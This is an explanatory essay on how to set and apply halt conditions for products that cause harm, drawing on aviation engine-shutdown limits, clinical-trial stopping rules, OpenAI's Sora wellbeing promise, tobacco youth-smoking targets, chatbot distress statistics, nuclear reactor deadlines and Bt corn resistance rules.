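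The FAA then asks the airframe and engine manufacturers how they are bringing the rate down. If it finds an unsafe condition, it may issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the problem. It may also withdraw the approval for long-distance flights, even if no single cause is unsafe, when all the causes together make the rate unacceptable. Airlines could still use the aircraft on routes that stay within 60 minutes of an airport. Exceeding the precise limit therefore triggers a review, which can lead to severe action but does not do so automatically.

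In 2007, the FAA reported that the engine shutdown rate had fallen to less than half its 1980s level, while long-distance twin-engine flights had grown from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004. Engines would probably have improved without the limits, since airlines have their own reasons to avoid shutdowns. But the growth in flights suggests that a demanding threshold need not stop a product's use from growing.

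A world average can stay within the limit even when one airline has a problem. Suppose one airline flies 5 percent of the hours and has a rate of 0.10, while everyone else has a rate of 0.01. The average is 0.0145, below the 0.02 limit, although that airline's engines are failing ten times as often as the others. This is a reason to monitor each airline as well, and the FAA has long expected airlines to track their own engines. A 12-month average is also slow to reflect changes. If the rate for the whole fleet jumped from 0.01 to 0.04 overnight, the average would take four months to reach 0.02.

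### False alarms and missed harms

Suppose a fleet flies 500,000 engine-hours in a year, which would take about 60 twin-engine aircraft flying 4,000 hours each. At a true rate of exactly 0.02, the expected number of shutdowns is 10, but the actual number will vary. If shutdowns happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k of them when m are expected as e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

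If a fleet were exactly at the limit of 10 expected shutdowns, an alarm set to sound at 11 would sound 42 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 16 cuts this false alarm rate to 4.9 percent. If the shutdown rate doubled, to 20 expected shutdowns, the alarm would still catch the harm 84 percent of the time and miss it 16 percent of the time.

A smaller fleet does much worse. With 50,000 engine-hours, or about six aircraft, only one shutdown is expected at the limit and two at double the limit:

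| Engine-hours | Alarm sounds at | False alarm when the rate is at the limit | Catches a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 11 shutdowns | 42% | 99% |
| 500,000 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 500,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 53% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |

An alarm set at four shutdowns would sound falsely only 1.9 percent of the time, but it would miss a doubled rate six times out of seven. No threshold keeps both errors low with so few hours, and the only real remedy is more data. Even the 250,000 hours that the FAA normally wants before approving a new combination are enough to catch a doubling only about half the time, if false alarms are to stay below 5 percent.

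A year without shutdowns in a small fleet is weak evidence of safety. A fleet whose true shutdown rate is double the limit still has a 14 percent chance of having none in 50,000 hours of flying. It would take about 150,000 hours without a shutdown to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 hours. Similarly, a company that has just launched a product should not treat an empty incident log as proof that its threshold is working.

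The usual 5 percent standard for false alarms is a convention that ignores their cost. The C/L rule can replace it. Suppose that a halt costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, as with the blanket, and that at the start of the year there was a 10 percent chance that the shutdown rate was double the limit and a 90 percent chance that it was at the limit. In the large fleet, a count of k shutdowns is 2^k × e^(−10) times as likely at the doubled rate as at the limit. The probability of a doubled rate is about 8 percent after 14 shutdowns and about 14 percent after 15, so the alarm should be set at 15, the first count that puts the probability above 10 percent. If the initial chance of a doubled rate were only 1 percent, the alarm should be set at 18.

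In the small fleet, the same calculation sets the alarm at two shutdowns, even though that gives a false alarm 26 percent of the time. The threshold is this low because missing the harm costs ten times as much as halting sales. When data are scarce and the possible harm is large, a seller who insists on few false alarms accepts missing most of the harm.

### The cost of looking again

These percentages apply to a single check at the end of the year. Checking more often makes it more likely that the count will cross the threshold by chance. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when run once, running it at five evenly spaced points as the data build up raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14 percent. With ten checks it is about 19 percent, and a company that keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

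Five independent tests would give 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. The figure is lower here because each check includes all the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree. But the error rate is still nearly three times what the company thinks it has accepted.

Medical researchers met this problem early because they have a duty to check for harm while a trial is still running. A trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, and an independent board examines the results at intervals so that a treatment that is killing people can be stopped before the trial ends. The board's stopping rules usually refer to a z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. If the treatment has no effect, the z-score at a single look has a 5 percent chance of being above 1.96 or below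 -1.96.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule in 1979 that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five evenly spaced looks and an overall error of 5 percent, the boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). The Haybittle-Peto rule, from work by John Haybittle in 1971 and Richard Peto and colleagues in 1976, is simpler. In its common form, every early look requires a result that would have less than a 0.1 percent probability under chance alone, and the final look uses the ordinary 5 percent standard.

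| Look | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | Equivalent chance probability | Haybittle-Peto z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 3.29 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 3.29 |
| Final | 2.04 | 4.1% | 1.96 |

Both rules set such strict thresholds for the early looks that those looks add little to the overall error. Under Haybittle-Peto, four early looks at 0.1 percent can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the final 5 percent. But either rule will stop a trial early on only if the harm is very clear. O'Brien-Fleming is especially strict at the first look, when a few bad outcomes could easily be chance. By the fourth look, it requires much less evidence than Haybittle-Peto.

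The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, used O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries in a trial of estrogen plus progestin, hormones that many women were already taking after menopause. The trial enrolled 16,608 women, and its board reviewed the results every six months. The investigators had set a lower standard of proof for harm than for benefit, allowing a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding harm and a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding benefit. They had also chosen breast cancer as the main harm to watch, and an index of several serious outcomes to show whether the treatment did more harm than good.

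In 2000 and 2001 the board had the investigators tell participants that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots were more common among women on the hormones. It let the trial continue because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. On 31 May 2002 the z-score for breast cancer reached 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.32. There had been 166 cases among women taking the hormones and 124 in the slightly smaller placebo group. The index also pointed towards net harm, and the board recommended stopping the treatment about three years early. The excess was about eight breast cancers per 10,000 women per year, which doctors could hardly have noticed in their own patients.

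A product on sale has no randomly chosen comparison group and no planned final look, so a company cannot simply copy these boundaries. It can still fix the number of checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. If the large fleet's 12-month count were tested every month, allowing each of the 12 checks no more than a 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm would keep the yearly chance below 5 percent. The alarm threshold would have to rise from 16 shutdowns to 20. Each check would then detect a doubled rate 53 percent of the time instead of 84 percent, though a lasting doubling would have several chances to set off the alarm. The correction is stricter than necessary, because 12-month counts taken a month apart share most of their data. American vaccine-safety researchers have used more exact methods for the same problem, with boundaries that allow for weekly checks.

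## Setting thresholds for harms to society

When a blanket burns someone, a doctor can usually identify the cause. Depression, addiction and unemployment have many causes, and a new product may add only a little to the total. Suppose that 10 percent of a country's 20 million teenagers are depressed, and that a fifth of all teenagers then start using an app that raises a user's risk from 10 to 11 percent. The rate among teenagers rises from 10 to 10.2 percent. A survey of 10,000 teenagers has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it would probably miss the change, even though the app has made 40,000 people depressed. The difference between users and non-users is five times larger, but unhappy teenagers may have been more likely to start using the app.

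These harms also take time to appear. Someone who cannot find a first job may earn less for years afterwards, and the full loss becomes clear long after the seller has built a business on the product. Many of the victims are not customers. A clerk who loses her job to software did not buy it, so she cannot refuse to order it, unlike the shops, which could refuse to order the blanket.

There is also no agreed tolerable level for these harms. HSE's limits cover deaths, and there is no standard figure for how many users may acceptably become addicted to an app. The people who benefit are also often different from those harmed. If software puts clerks out of work, their employer saves money and its customers may pay less. In the C/L rule, the cost of halting falls on one group and the loss from continuing falls on another, so comparing them involves judging how much each group's losses matter.

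Karnofsky suggested watching for harms of this kind and reacting to them. OpenAI and the American tobacco companies each went further and named a number in advance.

### The Sora promise

Sora was an OpenAI app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's. OpenAI launched it in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. In *Sora 2*, his blog post for the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, worried about how addictive such a service could become, so he set a test for it. Most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. Otherwise OpenAI would make major changes to the app, and if those failed it would "discontinue offering the service".

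This is closer to a halt condition than most promises about social harm, but it has only some of the six parts:

| Part | The Sora promise |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of users who feel that Sora has made their lives better |
| Threshold | Half of users |
| Source of the data | Not named |
| Decision-maker | "We" |
| Action | Significant changes, then closure if they fail, with no deadline for either |
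| Restart condition | None |

Missing the threshold would have triggered a review, with closure as a last resort. Because the promise had no deadline, OpenAI could have kept making changes indefinitely without breaking it.

OpenAI did plan to collect relevant data. Its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, promised to "periodically poll users on their wellbeing" and offer them changes to their feed. But OpenAI did not give the questions or commit to publishing the answers, and it does not appear to have published any. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy*, dated 3 February 2026, described a ranking system that favoured creativity over passive scrolling. OpenAI had already planned this at launch, so it is not evidence that a poll had led to changes.

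OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. The app had been open to the public for 175 days, so none of its public users had yet used it for six months. The blogger Manton Reece noticed that the timing closely matched the promise, but he attributed the closure to distraction and expense.

OpenAI's own explanation was also commercial. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up computing power, which Sora used heavily. Downloads had fallen 45 percent by January. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* adds that closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety risk before a possible stock market listing.

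Altman gave a longer account on a podcast in April. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power on its next generation of models and the agents they could run. He came closest to the original worry when discussing an abandoned plan to put Sora inside ChatGPT. According to iHeartMedia's press release for the podcast, *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), he said this would have created incentives leading to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". Business Today's *"I felt terrible…," said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026) reports that his concern was addictive behaviour. But he was explaining why OpenAI did not move Sora into ChatGPT, and he gave computing power as the reason for closing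 the app.

In July, Altman told another podcast that he had become addicted to TikTok while studying it for Sora, and had deleted the app after a three-hour session. The headline of The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) says that OpenAI shut down Sora "for the same reason", but the article attributes the shutdown to the cost of computing.

OpenAI's choice of what to shut down also suggests that the reason was a shortage of computing power. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API, which other companies' software used to reach the model. A shortage of computing power is a reason to close both, while worry about endless scrolling would be a reason to close the app but hardly the API.

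OpenAI therefore withdrew Sora for commercial reasons. It neither kept nor broke the promise, because it closed the app before the test could be completed. Nobody outside the company learned whether most users felt better off, and OpenAI could bring the app back without having to show anything about its effects.

### What the Sora test would have measured

If OpenAI had run the test, the result would have depended on whom it asked. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and 600 of them soon give it up. Of those 600, 150 think the app improved their lives, as do 280 of the 400 who stay. The app would pass a poll of current users, 70 percent of whom think it improved their lives, but fail a poll of everyone who tried it, where the figure is 43 percent. A fair poll would have to sample from everyone who opened an account six months earlier.

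The question is also hard to answer, because users have to imagine six months they did not live through. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested Facebook's effect directly by paying randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users reported slightly higher wellbeing than the ones who kept using Facebook. OpenAI could have run the same kind of experiment with a few thousand Sora users, though four weeks is too short to capture slow effects.

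A majority threshold does not measure how badly the minority fares. If 60 percent of a million users felt slightly better off and 10 percent developed a serious compulsion, Sora would have passed despite harming 100,000 people. A second threshold for serious harm would address this.

The test also left out everyone who did not use the app. Realistic fake videos affect the people whose faces appear in them and the people who later mistake them for news. A user could truthfully tell a pollster that Sora had improved her life even if her videos were making other people's lives worse. In criticism collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre after the closure, Gregory said that Sora had got people used to being unsure whether what they saw, including footage of war, was real, and that the consequences would outlast the app.

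### Targets for youth smoking

In June 1997, the tobacco industry and the attorneys general of 40 American states proposed a national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept new regulation in return for limits on the lawsuits against them. They also agreed to pay more if too many children went on using tobacco. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997) of the proposal contains these targets:

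| Years after the law's passage | Required fall in underage cigarette use | Required fall in underage smokeless tobacco use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 30% | 25% |
| 7 to 9 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 onwards | 60% | 45% |

The indicator was the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who used tobacco every day. The FDA would calculate it each year from a University of Michigan survey of school students, which the companies did not control. If the university materially changed its methods, the FDA would have to switch to an index that used the old ones. The emergency-visit survey used for tramadol had no protection against such changes.

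For each percentage point by which the fall in underage cigarette use missed its target, the cigarette companies would together pay $80 million, up to $2 billion a year. If underage smoking was down only 20 percent in year five, 10 points short of the target, they would owe $800 million. Each company would pay according to its share of the whole cigarette market. This avoided the impossible job of working out which company had caused which child to smoke, but it meant that a company that had kept its own brands away from children would still pay for those who smoked its rivals' brands.

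A company could ask for up to 75 percent of its payment back, but it had to pay first and then prove to the FDA that it had obeyed the law, taken all reasonably available measures and done nothing to undermine the targets. Education Week (1997) called this appeal a loophole. The burden of proof made it narrower than that word suggests, though much of what counted as "reasonably available" was open to dispute.

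The $80 million was an estimate of the industry's profit, over the smokers' lifetimes, from each extra point of underage smoking. In principle, the payment would take away the whole gain from recruiting children, but after a full rebate it would take away only a quarter. The cap also stopped the payment from growing once the industry was 25 points short. If youth smoking had not fallen at all by year ten, the industry would have been 60 points short. The formula would have given $4.8 billion, but the companies would have paid $2 billion, or $500 million after a full rebate.

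The penalty was small compared with the rest of the settlement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* put it at up to 8 cents a pack, against about 62 cents for the ordinary annual payments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Taking Action to Reduce Tobacco Use* (1998) pointed to the cap and the rebates, and warned that the settlement's measures might not achieve its goals. Estimates in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council assumed that the industry would miss the targets.

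Missing a target would have required the cigarette industry to make a payment that grew with the shortfall, but it would not have halted sales. Such a payment has an advantage over a halt when the indicator is noisy. If a chance fluctuation in the survey put the industry one point over the line, it would wrongly owe $80 million but could keep selling. People can therefore agree to a stricter threshold than they would accept if crossing it ended sales.

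The choice of baseline mattered almost as much as the targets because youth smoking had been rising and the proposal measured cigarette reductions from the average level over the previous decade. Domestic Policy Council's *Hatch-Feinstein Lookback Results* (1998), a memo on a later bill with the same targets, gives a baseline of 15.2 percent for daily smoking and a current rate of 18.2 percent. A 30 percent cut from the baseline would bring the rate to 10.6 percent, 42 percent below the rate at the time. That bill also charged more per point for larger misses, from $100 million for each of the first five points to $300 million for each point beyond ten.

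The settlement needed an Act of Congress. According to a report by the U.S. Senate, the bill to enact it raised the industry's payments to $516 billion and roughly doubled the penalties for missing youth-smoking targets. Supporters could not win enough votes to end debate, and the bill failed in June 1998. The states and the companies then reached a $206 billion settlement without Congress, which CancerNetwork described as far narrower. It contained no penalties for missing a youth-smoking target.

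Youth smoking fell anyway. In the Michigan survey, daily smoking among students in their last year of school dropped from 24.6 percent in 1997 to 11.4 percent in 2008. Cigarettes had become more expensive, and the states and health groups had run large campaigns against smoking. By a rough calculation, daily smoking across all the age groups in the proposal had fallen by about half from the baseline by 2008, short of the 60 percent reduction that would have been required by then. The companies would still have owed money despite this decline, for which they deserved only part of the credit. A seller held to a target for a harm with many causes can be rewarded or punished for things it did not do.

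### E-cigarettes and other people's benefits

E-cigarettes can help adult smokers quit, but they can also addict teenagers who would never have smoked. Under a 2009 American law, the FDA may authorize a new tobacco product only if its sale is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must consider the whole population, including people who do not use the product, and weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that other people will start.

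The FDA authorized its first e-cigarette, the Vuse Solo with tobacco-flavoured refills, in October 2021. The agency knew that about 10 percent of the high school students who used e-cigarettes named Vuse as their usual brand. Since 11.3 percent of high school students used e-cigarettes at the time, roughly 1.1 percent of all high school students usually used Vuse. The FDA decided that the likely benefit to adult smokers outweighed this risk, but it refused to authorize other flavours from the same company.

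The marketing order restricted advertising and required the company to report regularly on its sales, market research and new users. The FDA could suspend or withdraw the order if selling the product no longer protected public health, for example because significantly more young people had started using it. This is a review trigger, and "significantly" is as vague as the "high rates" of abuse in tramadol's condition, so nobody could tell in advance how large an increase in young users would be too large.

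The FDA could have set a numerical limit on teenage use. In a survey of 10,000 high school students, the difference between 1.1 and 2 percent is 90 students, which chance would rarely produce. Justifying the limit would have been harder. Suppose 100,000 adults switch from cigarettes to Vuse in one year and 20,000 teenagers start using it, and the next year 300,000 adults switch and 40,000 teenagers start. A limit on teenage use could take the product off the market even though its balance of benefit and harm had improved. A limit on the ratio of new teenage users to adult switchers would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how many adults must switch to make up for one teenager who starts.

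Taking one brand off the market might also do little to protect teenagers. In 2024 the brand that young American users named most often was Elf Bar, which the FDA had never authorized. Total youth use is therefore a poor indicator for any single product, and use of one brand can fall simply because teenagers have moved to another.

### Who should choose the number

Altman chose the threshold for Sora and could have dropped it at any time. A seller knows its product well but gains from a lenient threshold. Sora's test at least let users judge, which is reasonable for harms that fall on adults who chose the product. It is less reasonable for children, or for people whose judgement the product may have impaired, such as a heavy user of an addictive app who sincerely reports that it is good for him.

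When a product harms people who never bought it, an elected legislature has a better claim to decide how much harm to tolerate. Ministers decided this for the people living near the plants on Canvey Island, and Congress wrote the test that the FDA applies to e-cigarettes. The tobacco proposal began in private talks between the companies and state attorneys general, but it could not take effect without a public vote in Congress.

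Legislatures are slow, though, and the 1998 vote left the country with no youth target. A company that waits for legislation may sell its product for years without a threshold. It can instead propose its own, explain how it weighed the interests of people outside the company, and let an outside body do the measuring. Proposing a threshold would not give the company authority to decide what harm those people must accept, but it would give them a specific number to dispute.

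### A job-loss trigger tested on 2026 data

Suppose an AI company promised to stop selling its software to employers if AI was reducing employment among young people. Three sets of figures published in 2026 suggest how that promise would have worked.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring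 of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Different ways of writing the promise lead to different results:

| Sales stop if | Result |
|---|---|
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 10 percent below that of their peers | The American gap of 19 percent is well over the line |
| Hiring of young people falls more in exposed jobs than in others | Sales stop on the French data, but probably not on the Canadian data |
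| Total headcount in exposed jobs falls | Sales continue on the French data |

The second rule gives opposite results in France and Canada. AI may have affected the two countries differently, but the researchers may also have classified jobs differently, or hiring may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy. If a company wrote the rule without naming a country, both the company and its critics could pick whichever dataset suited them.

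Hiring and headcount also measure different things. If an office of 100 people normally loses and replaces ten each year but one year hires only five, hiring falls by 50 percent and headcount by only 5 percent. Hiring gives an earlier warning, but headcount comes closer to measuring the total loss of jobs, so a company could let a fall in hiring trigger a review and require a fall in headcount for anything more severe.

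Even if researchers established that AI had eliminated jobs, they would not know whose AI was responsible, because employers use many products. The tobacco proposal dealt with this problem by setting one target for the industry and dividing the payment by market share. A similar scheme could work for AI if a government imposed it. But a single company that halted sales based on national figures would be doing so over job losses caused mostly by its competitors.

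A halt is also a strange response to lost jobs, because it would take the software away from employers and workers who benefit from it, and the people already out of work might not get their jobs back. A payment that grew with the gap could instead support young people looking for work, much as the tobacco proposal would have spent most of the surcharge on reducing youth tobacco use.

### Distress in conversations with chatbots

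No AI company appears to have published a complete halt condition for addiction, job loss or damage to mental health. The Sora promise came closest, and Anthropic's scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks. But companies have begun to publish measurements they could use to set such a condition.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so small percentages meant a great many people:

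| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can significantly change the figures. It added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, but did not name a rate at which it would withdraw a model or restrict access to it.

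The rate of suicidal conversations with ChatGPT would make a bad threshold. Many users who have these conversations were in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it for help. The rate could rise because the chatbot was harming people or because more people in trouble trusted it. A company could also keep the rate down by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which might leave people worse off.

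Research on whether chatbots cause distress is at an early stage. In a study of how people use ChatGPT emotionally, OpenAI found that extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers could encourage a random group of users to cut back and compare them with users who weren't encouraged to. A company could then base its threshold on the difference in outcomes between the two groups.

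The quality of the chatbot's replies would be a more practical indicator, since the company controls it directly. OpenAI had already measured this on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, where an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. A company could promise to withdraw any model that scored below a threshold such as 90 percent when outside clinicians chose the conversations and marked the replies. With the scores OpenAI reported, the updated version would have passed by one point and the previous version would have failed.

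## Defining what stops and when sales resume

A company that promises to withdraw any chatbot scoring below 90 percent still has to say what "withdraw" means. It could close the chatbot to everyone that day, refuse new customers, or block conversations about suicide and leave the rest running. It might replace the chatbot with an older model, which could be weaker at other things. The company also has to say under what conditions it would bring the chatbot back.

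### Choosing how much to stop

The blanket company has similar choices:

| Choice | A narrow halt | A wide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Blankets with one supplier's charger | Every blanket the company makes |
| Place | The region where the burns happened | Every country |
| Customers | New buyers only | Owners too, who can no longer get replacement parts |
| Timing | Shops sell what they have, and no deliveries follow | Every shop clears its shelves the same day |

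A narrow halt costs less, so under the C/L rule weaker evidence can justify it. But it only works if the seller knows which units are dangerous. Suppose two suppliers each make half of the chargers, and all four burns involve chargers from the same supplier. Chance alone would produce that pattern one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that the other supplier's chargers are safe. The company could instead halt all sales at first, then release the half of the blankets with the other supplier's chargers once an outside laboratory has traced the fault to the first supplier's.

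Some halts cover only one use of a product. The FAA can withdraw an aircraft's approval for long-distance routes and still let airlines fly it on short ones. The seed company Pioneer kept selling a type of insect-killing corn after it stopped working well against one pest, the western bean cutworm, but changed its marketing so farmers knew what they were buying. The entomologist Chris DiFonzo said in DTN's *Cry1F Failure Confirmed* (2017) that no company had changed its marketing language because of resistance before.

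### People who depend on the product

When sales of one electric blanket stop, customers can usually buy another. But a patient who has taken tramadol every day for years may be physically dependent on it, and could go into withdrawal while still in pain if sales ended overnight. In 2019 the FDA warned that suddenly stopping opioids had led to severe withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

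When sales of a product stop, people may also switch to a more harmful one. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and inject. The economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula found in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) that heroin deaths then rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. This was not a halt in sales, since pain patients could still get the drug, but it had much the same effect on people who had been crushing the tablets.

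A seller can protect existing users by turning away only new ones, but this reduces use slowly. If a drug has 20,000 users and 2.5 percent of them stop each month, about 14,800 will still be taking it a year after the last new patient starts. A halt condition can also set a date for ending sales to existing users, with enough time for them to taper off or switch. The seller should choose that date before launch. Otherwise it can keep citing its customers' dependence as a reason to continue.

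### Shutting down a reactor in steps

American nuclear reactors already have timetables of this kind. Each operating licence includes "limiting conditions for operation", which state what equipment must be working. When a reactor does not meet a condition, the operator must shut it down or follow the remedial steps the licence allows.

Backup generators are a good example. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling pumps need electricity even if the grid fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model conditions for reactors designed by Westinghouse, which call for two connections to the grid and two diesel generators. If one generator fails, the operator has to meet these deadlines:

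| Time since the failure | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Checked both connections to the grid |
| 24 hours | Shown that the other generator does not share the fault, or test-started it |
| 72 hours | Repaired the failed generator |
| 78 hours, if the repair is late | Stopped the nuclear reaction, leaving the reactor hot |
| 108 hours, if the repair is late | Cooled the reactor to below about 93°C |

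If both generators fail, the operator has only two hours to restore one of them before the shutdown steps begin.

Running for three days with one generator adds some risk. Suppose a plant loses the grid once every 30 years, and the remaining generator fails one time in 50. The chance of losing both during those three days is 3/(30 × 365) × 1/50, or about 1 in 180,000. Shutting down immediately would not remove this risk, because the pumps would still need power. Other equipment could also fail during the rapid shutdown.

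The trigger is automatic because nobody has to decide at the 72-hour mark whether the reactor is dangerous. The restart condition is equally clear, since the repaired generator must start and carry its load in a test. But the NRC can change the deadline. In December 2016 a generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona broke down badly during a test. The NRC extended the ten days that the unit's licence allowed for repairs to 21 and then to 62, and the reactor kept running. The extensions may have been sensible, and the operator needed the NRC's approval for them.

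### What triggered a halt for Bt corn

Bt corn carries a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and makes a protein that kills certain insects when they eat the plant. Regulators planned mainly for the risk that insects would become resistant to the protein. A few insects carry genes that let them survive it, and where farmers plant a lot of Bt corn, those insects survive to breed. Resistant insects can then spread to the fields of farmers who never bought the seed.

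The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the corn as a pesticide. It treats the insects' vulnerability as a public good because that vulnerability lets farmers spray less. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016) reports that farmers used 0.21 pounds of insecticide per acre of corn just before Bt corn arrived and 0.02 pounds in 2010.

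Farmers must plant a refuge of corn without the Bt protein, where vulnerable insects can survive and mate with resistant ones, to slow resistance. EPA's *Terms and Conditions for Bt Corn Registrations* (2010) barred a farmer who seriously broke the refuge rules two years in a row from buying the company's Bt corn the next year, which in effect halted sales to that one customer.

The same terms included a regional halt for corn that targets caterpillars. It applied if unexpected crop damage led to "confirmed resistance" in one of three main pests: the European corn borer, the southwestern corn borer and the corn earworm. Confirmation required all of the following:

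- More than 30 percent of newly hatched larvae survive, and feed accordingly, in a test that imitates exposure to Bt corn in the field. This requirement covered only the two corn borers.
- Laboratory tests show that the resistance is genetic, and enough insects survive to suggest that the resistant version makes up at least 0.1, or a tenth, of all copies of the gene in the sampled population.
- The concentration of the protein that kills half of the insects is above the normal range for vulnerable populations (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval).

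For the corn borers, the requirement of 30 percent survival could be much stricter than the requirement of a gene frequency of 0.1. Suppose that only insects with two resistant copies of the gene survive, and that insects mate at random. At a frequency of 0.1, only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, would survive. For 30 percent to survive, the frequency would have to reach √0.3, or about 0.55. If one resistant copy were enough, 19 percent would survive at a frequency of 0.1, and 30 percent at about 0.16. Requiring all three results made a false alarm less likely, but it could also delay a halt until resistance was common.

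Once resistance was confirmed, the company had to act on this timetable:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| Immediately | "Stop sale and distribution" of the affected corn in the affected area, unless EPA agreed otherwise |
| Within 30 days | Notify EPA, affected customers and the public advisers who work with farmers |
| Within 90 days | Develop a plan for managing the resistance, which EPA had to approve |
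| In later seasons | Keep sales suspended until an approved local plan was in place |

Sales could therefore resume while the insects were still resistant, as long as an approved plan was in place. The phrase "unless otherwise agreed with EPA" also meant the company and the agency could agree to skip the halt altogether.

Even before confirmation, if the company had ruled out other explanations for the damage, it had to tell farmers to use other controls that season and destroy what was left of the crop within a month of harvest. EPA said it did not want these measures to wait for extensive scientific studies.

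### Why rootworm corn stayed on sale

The tests and the sales stop for caterpillars did not apply to the corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots. The 2010 terms for Monsanto's rootworm corn, which made the protein Cry3Bb1, contained no sales stop of their own. They referred to a separately approved plan and required insecticide on all the affected corn and its refuges if resistance was confirmed.

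EPA's *Bt Cry3Bb1 Corn Biopesticide Registration Action Document* (2007) had described what such a plan might contain. Resistance could be confirmed by a feeding test, or by growing the corn in a laboratory and finding that larvae had destroyed at least one ring of roots on half of the plants. Monsanto should then stop sales in the affected and neighbouring counties until resistance had fallen to "within 5 to 10% or one standard deviation of baseline levels". This condition for resuming sales was far stricter than having an approved plan, because the insects had to become vulnerable again. But EPA listed the sales stop among measures to use "as warranted", so it was not clearly automatic.

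In 2009, researchers in Iowa found rootworms that could survive Bt corn. According to the EPA's Office of Inspector General, companies had not reported the problem and denied the researchers' findings. The company concerned disputed that resistance had occurred and opposed a remedial plan until after the growing season, when a plan would no longer have been effective.

In January 2013, EPA announced that Cry3Bb1 might not fully control rootworm in parts of the Corn Belt. AgroPages' *US EPA reviews on corn rootworm resistance to Cry3Bb1* (2013) reprints the agency's statement that the data did not meet the registration documents' definition of "confirmed resistance". Monsanto agreed to teach farmers about crop rotation and to continue measuring the insects' susceptibility. Farmers had already bought most of their seed for that year, so even an immediate halt would have had little effect until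 2014.

EPA then asked outside scientists why resistance in rootworm was so hard to define. The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel's *A Set of Scientific Issues Being Considered by the Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) records their answers. Rootworm corn does not make enough of the protein to kill every vulnerable larva, so survivors are not necessarily resistant. The beetles breed only once a year and are hard to keep in a laboratory, and feeding tests had given highly variable results. When EPA asked what gene frequency should count as resistance, the panel replied that the question had no valid scientific answer because nobody had identified the genes responsible.

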